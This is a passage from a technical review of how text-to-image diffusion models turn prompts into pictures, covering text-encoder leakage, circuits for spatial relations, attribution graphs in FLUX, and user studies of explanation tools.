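T5 favoured the head noun wherever it appeared, while CLIP favoured whichever noun came first. Toker and colleagues suspect the training objective matters, since T5 was trained on text alone and CLIP was trained to match captions with pictures. The two encoders also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

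### Failures that looked right at an earlier layer

When DeepFloyd's final picture was wrong, a picture generated from an earlier layer of its text encoder was often correct. This happened in about 80% of failures on prompts with one coloured object or a simple relation, but in very few failures on prompts about rare animals and celebrities. The encoder may therefore lose some details after representing them correctly.

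The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a success at any earlier layer counted. If each of six earlier pictures had an independent 20% chance of being right, 74% of failures would have had an earlier success by luck.

Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, tried to recover the lost details. They used prompts such as "Knitted Mona Lisa" and "Glass Saturn", for which models tend to draw the familiar version. During the early denoising steps, they added a weighted copy of the encoder's first-layer vectors, c₁, to its final vectors, c:

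c′ = c + λc₁

In the category where this helped Stable Diffusion 3 most, agreement between picture and prompt, measured by a question-answering program, rose from 0.525 to 0.716. Stable Diffusion 2.1's score in the same category went from 0.516 to 0.514.

Won and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the final vectors can't contain more information about the prompt than the first-layer vectors do. But the theorem doesn't show that the later layers lose any information. And if we used it to choose the best vectors, we would choose the raw words over any encoding of them.

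Some of the gain may come merely from disturbing the text vectors while the layout is forming, which could make the model less likely to settle on the familiar picture. In the paper's comparisons, all four alternative ways of using the first-layer vectors also raised Stable Diffusion 3's score in that best category, to between 0.617 and 0.658, even though one kept only the part of those vectors that was aligned with the final ones and another kept only the rest.

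### The token that holds the pelican

Because information moves between tokens inside the encoder, a word's meaning may end up in only some of its tokens. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues tested this in *Follow the Flow* (2025) by encoding a whole prompt, then keeping one token's vector and replacing the others with padding vectors. If the model can still draw the object, that token's vector must contain enough information to produce it. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge.

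The researchers ran the test on 3,891 words and fixed phrases with FLUX.1 Schnell, and a vision-language model judged the pictures. In 89% of cases, at least one token could produce the object alone. Among words and phrases with several tokens, 52% of the tokens could not do this.

After these redundant tokens were removed from 339 prompts, 99% of the prompts that had produced a successful picture still did. The overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%, so about 12 more prompts succeeded than before.

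In CLIP, which SDXL Turbo uses, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. When a single token from a word or phrase could produce the object, it was usually the last one. This agrees with the causal tracing result, where attributes were restored only at a subject's last token. But for 55% of words and phrases, no single token was enough. CLIP's end-of-text token contains much of the prompt's information when it leaves the encoder, unlike Qwen-Image's template tokens. Used alone, it produced a matching picture 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt.

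### When a pool becomes a pool table

Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether a word's vector had picked up other objects from the prompt. They generated one picture from the word as encoded within the prompt and another from the word encoded alone, then looked for objects that appeared only in the first. They found such objects in about 11% of 15,950 pairs. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" contained no visible trace of green, so the image network has to combine the color and the animal itself.

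Some of this mixing is useful, because context often determines what a word means. It is called semantic leakage when it gives a word the wrong meaning. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. In "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the zebra was drawn as a zebra crossing.

To study leakage, the researchers collected 110 prompts that were clear to people but had produced the wrong picture. In 93% of cases, encoding the full prompt gave the ambiguous word's vector the wrong meaning, while encoding the word with only its own modifiers, as in "standing zebra", gave it the right one. The researchers then put the vectors from these shorter phrases into the encoded full prompt and generated the picture again.

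| Model | Wrong meaning, unmodified | With a separate region for each object | With clean vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |

The middle column shows results for RAG-Diffusion, an existing method that restricts each object to a box in the picture. The starting rates are high because of how the researchers chose the prompts, so they don't show how common leakage is. Only the vectors for the misread words changed, while the image network stayed the same, so the drop is strong evidence that the leakage comes from those vectors.

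The same edit also worked on a gender stereotype. FLUX drew a fashion runway for "a businesswoman on a runway" and an airport runway for "a businessman on a runway". Replacing the vector for "runway" with one encoded from that word alone made FLUX draw the businesswoman at an airport.

For Google's closed model Nano Banana, Kaplan and colleagues changed the prompts instead. For example, they replaced "baseball stadium" with "football stadium" and checked whether the bats changed from sports equipment to animals. By this measure, 26% of the prompts showed leakage, and 42% did when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one. This order effect fits an encoder that passes information only forwards, but the pictures alone aren't enough to establish that the error arose in the encoder.

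### Newer image networks need less from the encoder

Clean vectors fixed most of the leakage even though they contained nothing about the rest of the prompt. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the context from every word. For "a red cube", they collected unrelated sentences with "red" in the same position, encoded them and averaged the vectors for "red". They did this for each word, so the vectors described the words and their order, but not how the words related to one another.

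With averaged vectors in place of the normal ones, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein still distinguished "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". A vision-language model compared pictures made from the two kinds of vectors. For most models and prompt sets, it judged the pictures from the averaged vectors at least as good in 65% or more of comparisons. It judged those from the normal vectors at least as good in 70% to 90%, so context still helped somewhat. Context mattered more for long prompts, where the figure for the averaged vectors fell to between 41.5% and 57%, and for prompts that asked for written text, where it was between 24% and 37%.

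The older U-Nets failed almost completely. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.2% and SDXL scored 4%. Both use CLIP, and the averaging destroys the prompt summary in CLIP's end-of-text token, which may explain part of the failure. But when the researchers gave a U-Net and a diffusion transformer the same T5 encoder on a synthetic benchmark, the U-Net still did much worse, scoring 26% against the transformer's 68%.

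In diffusion transformers, the encoder therefore doesn't have to determine which box is on top, because the image network can do so from the words and their positions. The network can still use context from the encoder, even when it's misleading, as the pool table example shows.

### Peppers and fingers

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, use the image model to rewrite a concept in terms of other words. Their method, Conceptor, replaces the concept's word with a weighted sum of word vectors:

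w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ, with every α ≥ 0

To find the weights for "nurse", the method generates 100 pictures of nurses with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and adds noise to them. A small network takes each word's vector and assigns the word a weight. The weighted sum of the vectors replaces "nurse" in "a photo of a nurse", and the image model estimates the noise. Training adjusts the small network, but not the image model, to reduce the error in that estimate. An extra term in the loss keeps the weighted sum of the 50 words with the largest weights close in direction to the sum over all the words, so the rest can be discarded.

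For a single picture, the method removes words from the sum one at a time and generates the picture again from the same noise. If CLIP scores the new picture as nearly identical to the original, the word stays out. For one picture of sweet peppers, only "pepper" and "fingers" remained. "Pepper" gave the peppers their general appearance, and "fingers" gave them their long shape. For 67 of 100 pictures generated for "painter", the remaining words included the name of at least one famous artist.

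Chefer and colleagues tested the sums on 188 concepts by generating new pictures from them. The new pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 9.8 from the originals, compared with at least 18.2 for the other methods they tried and 7.1 between two sets of originals. This shows that the sums reproduce the pictures well. In a survey, people preferred Conceptor's list of words to lists from two other methods in 70% of 160 responses, but this shows only that they find the words plausible.

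Neither test shows that this is the only list that would work. Suppose word vectors had just two numbers, with "pepper" at (1, 0), "fingers" at (0, 1) and "chilli" at (1, 1), and the learned sum was (2, 2). That sum could be two parts "pepper" plus two parts "fingers", two parts "chilli" alone, or one part of each of the three words. All three combinations give the same vector, and so the same picture, which means no test on the pictures could distinguish them.

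CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in each vector, so many combinations of tokens give the same result, as Chefer and colleagues acknowledge. Limiting the sum to 50 words rules out many exact ties, but different lists can still produce very similar pictures. The method also removes words one at a time, so if either of two words would do, the one that stays may depend on which it tries removing first.

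The lists were fairly stable. When the procedure was rerun with new training pictures and a new starting point, about 80% of the top ten words stayed the same for concrete concepts and 72% for abstract ones. Across all 50 words, 58% stayed the same for concrete concepts and 51% for abstract ones. This shows that the procedure tends to prefer certain words, but the preference could come from the small network or from an earlier filter that uses CLIP to keep only the 5,000 words closest to the training pictures.

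The sum also differs from the vector the model normally uses. It removed noise from pictures of the concept better than the concept's own word did, because it was trained for that task. When someone types "sweet peppers", the encoder never receives the word "fingers". The decomposition shows that adding some of the vector for "fingers" helps reproduce the shape, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept of fingers to draw peppers.

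### What the image model can make of a vector

If the image model draws a pelican from the vector for "lic" with padding in every other position, that vector must carry enough information for the model to draw one. If no pelican appears, the result is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the model may be unable to use it.

Kaplan and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities for objects that the image model could not draw from any of their tokens. They passed the vectors to T5's own text decoder and asked it to describe them. The descriptions were correct in 67% of cases. FLUX could not draw a tuba from the vectors for "tuba", for example, but the decoder described them as "a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece". The pictures alone would have wrongly suggested that the encoder had lost this information.

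The problem is greater when the image model wasn't trained on vectors like the ones it is given. Diffusion Lens gives it vectors from the encoder's earlier layers, but the model was trained only on those from the last layer. If the image shows the cake on top of the cloud only when the vectors come from the last layer, the encoder may have worked out the relation there, or it may have done so earlier in a form the image model can't use. Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the two models in that study, is also the one that almost always failed on the averaged vectors, even though these still identified each word and its position.

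Training the image model on an earlier layer of the text encoder can give a different result. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used the language model Mistral-7B as the text encoder and got better pictures from layer 15 than from the last of its 33 layers. This training avoids the problem of unfamiliar vectors, but it shows what information a new image model can learn to use, which may be more than an existing model could.

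## Circuits: how a relation or an attribute reaches the picture

The prompts "a cup to the left of a table" and "a table to the left of a cup" could activate the same features for "cup", "table" and "left of", so a list of those features doesn't explain why the model puts the cup on the left for the first prompt. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that applies the relation to the right object.

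To learn how a relation or an attribute reaches the picture, researchers can train a small model on a task simple enough that they can analyze the whole computation, or they can trace part of the computation in a large model that people use.

### A world of two shapes

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 simple pictures. Each picture had two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, on a grey background. Its caption, such as "red square is above blue circle", gave one of eight relations: left, right, above, below or one of the four diagonals. The captions varied the wording of the relation and left out each colour word half the time.

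The models follow the design of PixArt, an open diffusion transformer in which the prompt enters only through cross-attention, as it does in Stable Diffusion 1. The largest has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and represents the picture as an 8-by-8 grid of image tokens.

Wang and colleagues trained the same network with T5, CLIP, and two deliberately simple text encoders. One gave each word a fixed random vector and added a signal for the word's position in the caption, so the vector for "square" contained nothing about the relation. The other used random vectors without the position signal.

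| Text encoder | Right shapes with the right colours | Relation also right | Relation right after adding "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with word order | 85.5% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Random vectors without word order | 41.5% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| T5 | 82.0% | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 77.2% | 75.9% | 78.2% |

When both requested objects appeared in the picture, the relation between them was correct about 98% of the time with the three encoders that had word order. The abstract calls the accuracy near-perfect, which is true of the relation but not of the whole picture, since a relation counts as correct only if both objects are there.

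This task requires word order but not a pretrained language model. Without word order, the network paired shapes and colours correctly about half as often, and got the relation right in half of those pictures. We would expect this if it chose at random both which shape was red and which one went on top.

### One prompt through the circuit

The largest model has 144 cross-attention heads, each with a separate map for every word and denoising step. To find the relevant heads, Wang and colleagues grouped the image tokens by object and the words by type, then averaged the attention between each pair of groups over the steps. Two heads stood out in the model with random word vectors and word order. Head 8 in layer 2 links the first-named object to the relation words, and head 3 in layer 4 links each object to the word for its shape.

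For the prompt "red square is below and to the right of blue circle", the circuit works like this:

1. At the first denoising step, the latent is pure noise, but each image token contains a signal for its position in the grid.
2. The head in layer 2 compares each position with the relation words. Positions towards the lower right get high scores, and positions towards the upper left get low ones.
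3. Where the score is high, the head adds a tag to the image token. In effect, the tag marks the place for the first-named object.
4. In layer 4, tagged positions attend to "square", the first shape word in the caption, and the head adds information about squares to them. The positions where the circle will appear attend to "circle".
5. Over the next steps, the attention narrows to the two objects. Both are visible in their final places after about four to six of the 14 steps.

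If the caption began with "blue circle" instead, the tag would assign the lower right to the circle. The relation words select a region, and the tag connects that region to one of the two objects.

The scores in the layer-2 head come from multiplying two projected vectors:

s(p) = (W_q e_p) · (W_k v)

Here e_p is the position signal at p, v is the vector for the relation word, and W_q and W_k are the head's learned weights. Wang and colleagues calculated these scores directly from the weights and found that each relation's scores rise smoothly across the picture. The scores for "above" are highest at the top, and the scores for "below and right" are the sum of those for "below" and "right".

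As a simplified example, suppose the horizontal and vertical coordinates x and y run from −1 to 1, with y increasing downwards, and the score for "lower right" is (x + y)/√2. The lower-right corner scores 1.41, the centre 0 and the upper-left corner −1.41. If the only competing word always scores 0, the softmax gives "lower right" 80% of the attention in the lower-right corner, 50% in the centre and 20% in the upper-left corner.

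### Do the two heads do the work?

Wang and colleagues removed the contribution of the relation words from one head at a time. Doing this in the layer-2 head reduced relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while doing it in other heads had a negligible effect. They count a shape to the upper right as "above", so two shapes placed at random would pass roughly 30% of the time. At 33%, the model may therefore have kept very little of its ability to depict relations.

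Removing the shape words from the layer-4 head had a smaller effect. Shape accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, so the model could still draw most shapes correctly some other way.

A further test supports the order of the steps. The researchers combined the layer-2 head's output with the position signals and gave the result to the layer-4 head in place of the normal image tokens. The tagged positions then attended to "square". The pattern was weak when the layer-4 head received only the position signals.

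The circuit isn't complete. Several heads together link the second object to the relation, and the two main heads account for place and shape but not colour. Similar relation heads appeared in two of the three smaller models. The smallest, with three layers of three heads each, had no such head and got the exact relation right only about 5% of the time.

### When "circle" contains the relation

With T5 as the encoder, the same network learned a different circuit. When Wang and colleagues blocked attention to one word at a time, blocking the relation words had little effect. Blocking the second shape word reduced relation accuracy by about 50%, and blocking the first reduced it by 15%. T5 had already encoded the relation in its representations of the shape words, so the image network could get it from "circle" without using "below".

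To isolate the relation, the researchers approximated the vector for the second shape word as a sum of parts:

v(circle in this caption) ≈ v(second shape) + v(second colour) + v(first shape) + v(relation)

The relation part accounted for about 12% of the variation in these vectors when they left T5 and about 21% after the image network first processed the text. A head in layer 3 turned this part into the same kind of slope across the picture as before.

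The researchers then edited the vector for "square" in a caption that put a blue circle to the lower left of a red square. They subtracted the vector's "lower left" part and added three times the "lower right" part. In their examples, the objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. This is good evidence that the network uses the relation stored in the shape word's vector, although the edit was stronger than a normal caption would produce.

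An attention heat map would be misleading here. A map for "below" would suggest that the relation had little effect on the picture, and a map for "circle" would not show that the word also determined where the square went.

The T5 version was also easily disrupted by changes in wording. Adding "the" before the second shape lowered relation accuracy from 80.8% to 49.8%, although shape and colour accuracy rose slightly. Across prompts that covered all the relations, the first object appeared on average 34 pixels too far left and 25 pixels too high relative to the second, in a picture 128 pixels wide. The added word had shifted T5's vector for the second shape word in a direction that affected the image network in the same way as a change of relation. Inverted sentences and synonyms for the colours also severely reduced relation accuracy.

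Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to this circuit getting both the object and the relation from one word. But the CLIP version also relied mainly on the second shape word, and adding "the" did not harm it. The fragility may come more from how T5's vectors respond to an extra word, combined with training captions that all followed one pattern. A model trained on ordinary captions would have seen "the" many times.

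The researchers also tried their tools on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model. It was so poor at relations that only 8 of 30 pairs of objects gave usable results. For "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. They identified three likely relation heads from the model's weights but didn't report switching them off, so the evidence for a similar circuit in a pretrained model is weak.

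### Tracing features through FLUX

*DifFRACT* takes the other approach and traces features in FLUX.1 Schnell. It uses transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders to show how a later layer computes its features from earlier ones.

A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for a layer. It receives the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

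z = ReLU(W_enc x + b),  y′ = W_dec z + c

Here x is the layer's input, z is the list of feature strengths, and y′ is the predicted output. The transcoders replace feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The input is adjusted for the denoising step, because activations change as noise is removed.

FLUX.1 Schnell has 57 blocks, and the first 19 have separate weights for text and image tokens. The researchers trained separate transcoders for the text and image sides of each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features each.

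They then chose one feature at one position and denoising step as the target, and calculated what contributed to it. The result is an attribution graph, in which the points are features and the connections show how much each one raised or lowered another. In simplified form, a connection's strength is

A = z · (g · f)

where z is the source feature's strength, f is the direction it adds to the activations, and g describes how the target responds to changes in the activations.

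Suppose the target is a "blue" feature on a cup. A text feature for "blue" with a strength of 4 and a response of 0.5 contributes 2. A text feature for "red" with a strength of 3 and a response of −0.2 contributes −0.6. If the transcoders' errors add another 0.3, the total is 1.7. Repeating the calculation for the "blue" text feature shows what activated it.

The contributions add up like this only if the rest of the computation is linear, so the researchers hold the attention shares and part of the normalization at the values they had for that prompt. They also limit the search to 1,000 features, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Even after pruning, a typical graph for an image feature has about 310 points and 16,000 connections, so people have to group features by hand to get a readable explanation.

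### From the prompt to the picture

The researchers built graphs for 20 image features at each of FLUX.1 Schnell's four steps. Connections from the text side accounted for 89.9% of the total contribution at the first step but 5.4% at the last, when almost all of it came from the image side.

An intervention confirmed that timing matters. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. This fits Li and colleagues' result in Qwen-Image, where the heads that read the prompt mattered little after the early steps. The late image features still encode the prompt's content, but the network no longer needs to get it from the text.

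The image side's share also rose in the other models, from 22.1% to 93.9% in FLUX.1-dev and from 8.5% to 63.9% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Stable Diffusion therefore depends on the text for longer.

### Giving the cup its colour

FLUX has an image feature that is active on red regions of any object. The feature's graph includes text features for the word "red", for related colours such as orange, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes. This shows what makes a region red, but binding also requires the model to direct each colour to the right object in a prompt such as "a red apple and a blue cup".

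The best clue in *DifFRACT* is that, for the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for redness included text features for "left". When the researchers swapped the two objects, the graph included features for "right" instead. These position features were active across the whole phrase about the red object, so "red", "house" and "left" had become linked on the text side. FLUX also uses T5, and the result resembles that of the toy model, where T5 mixed the relation into the shape words.

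To test the link, the researchers strengthened "right" and suppressed "left". The red object moved to the right half in 85% of 80 pictures. Suppressing "left" alone at the same strength moved it in 39%. The reverse edit, which favoured the side where the object already was, left the composition unchanged in 97.5%. The useful range was narrow, since the edit ruined 59 of the 80 pictures at three times the strength.

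This shows that text features for position affect where the red object goes. The researchers found no clearly interpretable position features on the image side, so the result doesn't explain how the picture acquires the arrangement.

The evidence on colours that reach the wrong object is weaker. In the graph for the blue cup, the researchers found a few "red" text features whose contributions were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of the main features. If these caused colour leakage, strengthening them should turn the cup red. Over 16 prompts with a red and a blue object, strengthening them turned the blue object red in 25% of pictures, but the surroundings red in 62.5%. The features can add red, but they don't reliably determine which object gets it.

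*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) finds that colour can also travel through the text tokens when a model works from a reference picture. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the reference damaged the transfer of colour and style far more than blocking the image tokens did. A person's identity, however, went directly from the reference to the new picture. This suggests that different attributes can take different routes, but it doesn't explain how colours in an ordinary prompt reach the right object, since those colours start out as words.

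### The white stop sign

Image models often draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for redness, text features on "stop sign" increased redness and features for "white" reduced it. The "stop sign" features had the stronger effect, so the model's learned association between stop signs and red overrode the prompt.

The researchers tried to correct this by suppressing the image feature for red together with three text features from its graph. Suppressing any four features might work better than suppressing one, so they compared several ways of choosing the other three. They used eight prompts with unusual colours and made 240 pictures per method, and one person labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

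| Features suppressed with "red" | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only "red" itself | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Three most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over features that are often active together with "red" was 5.4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Choosing features with the graph also destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 points, but that gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures. This is decent evidence that the graph finds features that matter, but not that it finds them much better than a simpler method.

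The edits were also extreme, because they multiplied each feature's strength by −80 instead of setting it to zero. For "a blue strawberry on a white plate", suppressing the graph's features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures. The associations that make a strawberry red may also help produce the strawberry itself.

The advantage was larger in the other two models. These figures cover only the pictures in which the unmodified model drew the usual colour, and a vision-language model did all the labelling.

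| Model | Colour fixed, graph | Colour fixed, active together | Destroyed, graph | Destroyed, active together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

The general result therefore holds beyond FLUX.1 Schnell, although the correction destroyed a third of the objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers didn't repeat their experiments on position or colour leakage in either model.

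### When the text is right and the picture is wrong

In some graphs, the text side contains the right information but the picture doesn't follow it. For "a room without a cat", FLUX had active text features for emptiness, yet drew a cat in more than 90% of pictures. Strengthening those features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the animal every time. The word "cat" apparently had a much stronger connection to the picture than "without" did.

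The model had a different problem with numbers. For prompts that asked for five objects, the unmodified model drew 5.31 on average. Strengthening the text features for a number changed this average to 4.33 for "three", 5.49 for "four", 6.44 for "five" and 8.05 for "seven", so the counts were in the right order but didn't match the numbers. In the graph for five apples, the features for several neighbouring numbers were active at once, which may partly explain the mismatch.

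These examples came from an exploratory search in which the researchers looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and pursued the ones that suggested a testable explanation. They say they didn't select cases by whether the intervention worked, and the failures they report support this. But the cases don't show how often a graph for a randomly chosen feature would give a useful explanation.

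### How much of the computation each study covers

When the target is an image feature, other features in the pruned graph account for 46% of its value, excluding constant terms. Another 12% comes directly from the prompt's vectors and the noisy latent that enter the first block. Errors account for 30%, which includes both what the transcoders failed to predict and features that the search didn't follow further. The remaining 12% or so comes from small contributions that the researchers discarded. The graphs are much more complete for text features, where other features account for 84% of the target's value.

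These percentages describe one target feature, not the picture. The graphs leave out the text encoder, the last three blocks with separate text and image weights, and all 38 blocks that process text and image together. When the researchers replaced all 32 feed-forward layers with their transcoders, FLUX still produced similar compositions, but fine details changed. The researchers judged the interventions by the finished picture, so the results also depend on dozens of blocks the graphs don't describe.

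Because *DifFRACT* holds the attention shares fixed, its graph can show that information from "left" reached a position, but it also can't show why that position attended to "left". This would leave the central step unexplained in the toy model with random word vectors, where the comparison between the relation word and each position determines where the object goes.

Wang and colleagues could examine that step because they knew every concept in the data, could score every picture automatically and could retrain the network with a different encoder. But changing the encoder changed the circuit, even though the accuracy was about the same, so a circuit found in a toy model can't be assumed to exist in FLUX. Spingarn and colleagues found that FLUX can also work out relations from word vectors stripped of their context, so it may be able to use something like the circuit found with random word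 vectors, as well as the relations that T5 mixes into its word vectors. Testing this would require tracing how FLUX computes its attention with and without T5's context.

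## Do explanations help people understand or predict the model?

Few people outside the field will read an attribution graph with thousands of connections, so tools for the public offer something simpler, such as a heat map, an animation or a pair of pictures to compare. Researchers have tested several of these tools on users but measured different things. A person may like an explanation, learn from it how the system works, use it to get a better picture, or use it to predict what the model will do with a new prompt.

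An explanation that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. Someone might like a heat map for "mouse" and still wrongly expect the mouse to disappear when they delete the word from the prompt.

### Learning how the system works

*Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) presents a web page that animates how Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a picture. Users choose one of 13 prompts, move through the denoising steps and open each part of the model for more detail. They can also change the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt, and compare two prompts that differ in a few words.

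The researchers recruited people online who were interested in image generators but said they knew little about AI. Each person used both Diffusion Explainer and the blog post on Stable Diffusion that ranked highest on Google. Half started with the tool and half with the post. Of the 56 people who passed the screening, 44 preferred Diffusion Explainer. Participants also rated how well each one explained particular topics, from 1 to 5.

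| Topic | Diffusion Explainer | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt guides the picture | 4.18 | 3.55 |
| What changing the prompt does | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Guidance scale | 4.29 | 2.91 |
| Random seed, which sets the starting noise | 4.25 | 2.88 |

These ratings show only that people felt they had learned more, though the paper claims "substantial learning benefits". Participants also took a quiz, but it was meant to exclude anyone who hadn't used the tools, and the questions were deliberately easy. One asked which guidance scale values Diffusion Explainer offered. The comparison also favored Diffusion Explainer, because the blog post had to explain the U-Net and its training, which Diffusion Explainer leaves out.

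Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, tested a website that shows heat maps. Their method works backwards through the U-Net and divides the output's relevance among the parts of each layer. The 35 participants rated their understanding of Stable Diffusion at 1.97 out of 5 before using the site and 3.83 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the heat maps and how much from the accompanying text. The question for the earlier rating begins "Before using this website", which suggests that participants gave both ratings at the end, when they may have wanted to report progress.

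The site's own example also shows that people can understand a display without knowing whether it is accurate. For "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill", the words "cat" and "sitting" had most of the relevance at the last step, and "window" had very little. Either the model no longer needed "window" by then, or the scores are wrong. Auman and colleagues don't report removing the word to find out which.

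There is some evidence that people learn how the model behaves when they can intervene while it generates a picture. In *Exploring User-Centric Generative Models*, Evirgen (2023) gave 12 people PromptZEN, a tool that replaces a word of the prompt during chosen denoising steps and shows the picture forming. Several participants worked out that early steps set the scene and late ones affect texture, which matches what researchers have found with probes and sparse autoencoders. One participant had at first thought it best to wait for something recognizable before adding a keyword. By then it is often too late to move an object, so seeing accurate half-finished pictures had encouraged a wrong idea about when to intervene. This evidence consists of comments from a handful of people.

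### Four explanations for 473 people

Evirgen also ran a much larger study of explanations. To decide what to test, he interviewed eight people who had used text-to-image tools regularly for at least a year. They wanted to know which words in a prompt had affected the picture, and to predict and control future pictures, but had little interest in debugging the model. One complained that a phrase that worked in one prompt often had a different effect in another.

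From these interviews, he developed four kinds of explanation for prompts made up of keywords.

| Explanation | How it works |
|---|---|
| Redacted prompt | Removes random keywords until CLIP scores the new picture as different enough, then shows both pictures |
| Heat map | Averages a keyword's cross-attention over all heads and steps |
| Linear regression | Gives each keyword a weight, using pictures related to that keyword to approximate the generated one |
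| Image gallery | Shows existing pictures whose prompts contain the keyword and resemble the user's prompt |

He then tested the explanations on 473 inexperienced users recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who gave 5,676 responses across six tasks. People learned new keywords from the explanations but struggled with keywords that changed the whole theme of a picture. They often overestimated how well they had understood. They preferred explanations based on examples, usually wanted one or two kinds at a time, and performed worse when they had more.

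People preferred examples even though a gallery contains no information about how the model made the picture in question. A gallery can still be useful because it shows what "cyberpunk" did in many other pictures, which is a reasonable guide to what it will do in the next one, while a heat map describes a single run.

The heat maps also had a weakness that users couldn't see. Evirgen rescaled each keyword's average attention H′ so that it always ran from 0 to 1:

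H = (H′ − min H′) / (max H′ − min H′)

Suppose average attention across the picture ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 for "teddy bear" and from 0.010 to 0.012 for "cyberpunk". After rescaling, both maps peak at 1, although "cyberpunk" received almost no attention anywhere. One of the eight experienced users had hoped to use heat maps to see when a word was ineffective, but rescaling removes some of the information needed to tell.

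### Getting a better picture

*PROMPTCHARM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024; not the team that studied circuits for spatial relations) presents a tool for refining prompts, built on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DAAM. Words with more attention have a darker background, and pointing at a word highlights the matching region of the picture. A slider multiplies the word's contribution in the cross-attention layers by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Users can also search for styles, have a program rewrite their prompt, and repaint part of the picture.

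In one study, 12 people tried to reproduce three target pictures, using a different tool for each. The researchers scored the results with SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are in structure, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.648 with PromptCharm, 0.574 with a version that had only the automatic rewriting, and 0.479 with a plain text editor. For the simplest target, which had one subject, PromptCharm and the rewriting version scored almost the same, at 0.708 and 0.707.

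Another 12 people made pictures of their own design and rated how well the results matched their expectations. On a seven-point scale, they gave PromptCharm 5.9, the rewriting version 4.8 and the text editor 4.4.

In the first study, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the attention display's coloured words were helpful, and one said, "Then I know how to adjust the attention." But the two simpler versions lacked the slider, the style search and the repainting as well as the display, so the studies can't show whether the display itself improved anyone's pictures. Nine of the same 12 participants mentioned the slider when explaining why they preferred PromptCharm, and eight mentioned the style search. A version with the slider but without the coloured words would have isolated the display's effect.

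One participant's comment shows how readily people explain a result in terms of attention. Using the plain text editor, this person kept getting several penguins until they changed "playing" to "rolling", and concluded that "the model might have a high attention on this word". The edit showed that "playing" affected the image, but it wasn't evidence about attention, which the participant never saw.

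People can also learn from their own attempts without seeing inside the model. *PrompTHis* (Guo, Shao and colleagues, 2024) arranges a user's pictures in a graph and labels the links with the words that changed between prompts. The paper describes an artist whose prompt contained "head" and "shoulder" and produced a picture with shampoo in it. Comparing prompts with and without those words would show what to change, though not where in the model the association arose. Eleven amateurs tested the system, and the researchers also interviewed five professionals and another amateur. All of them found it helpful for understanding their prompt history.

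### A map for every step

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* describes a 2026 tool that shows how attention changes during generation, which an ordinary DAAM map does not show. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 60 prepared prompts, with 16 samples of starting noise for each. Users move a slider through the 30 denoising steps and compare the maps for two words, such as "apple" and "table". One panel shows where the maps overlap, and another subtracts one map from the other to show which word has more attention at each position.

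A timeline shows how spread out the attention is, measured by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a word's attention at position i. The entropy is about 1.39 when attention is spread evenly over four positions and 0 when it is all at one. A falling curve therefore means attention is becoming concentrated, and the maps show where.

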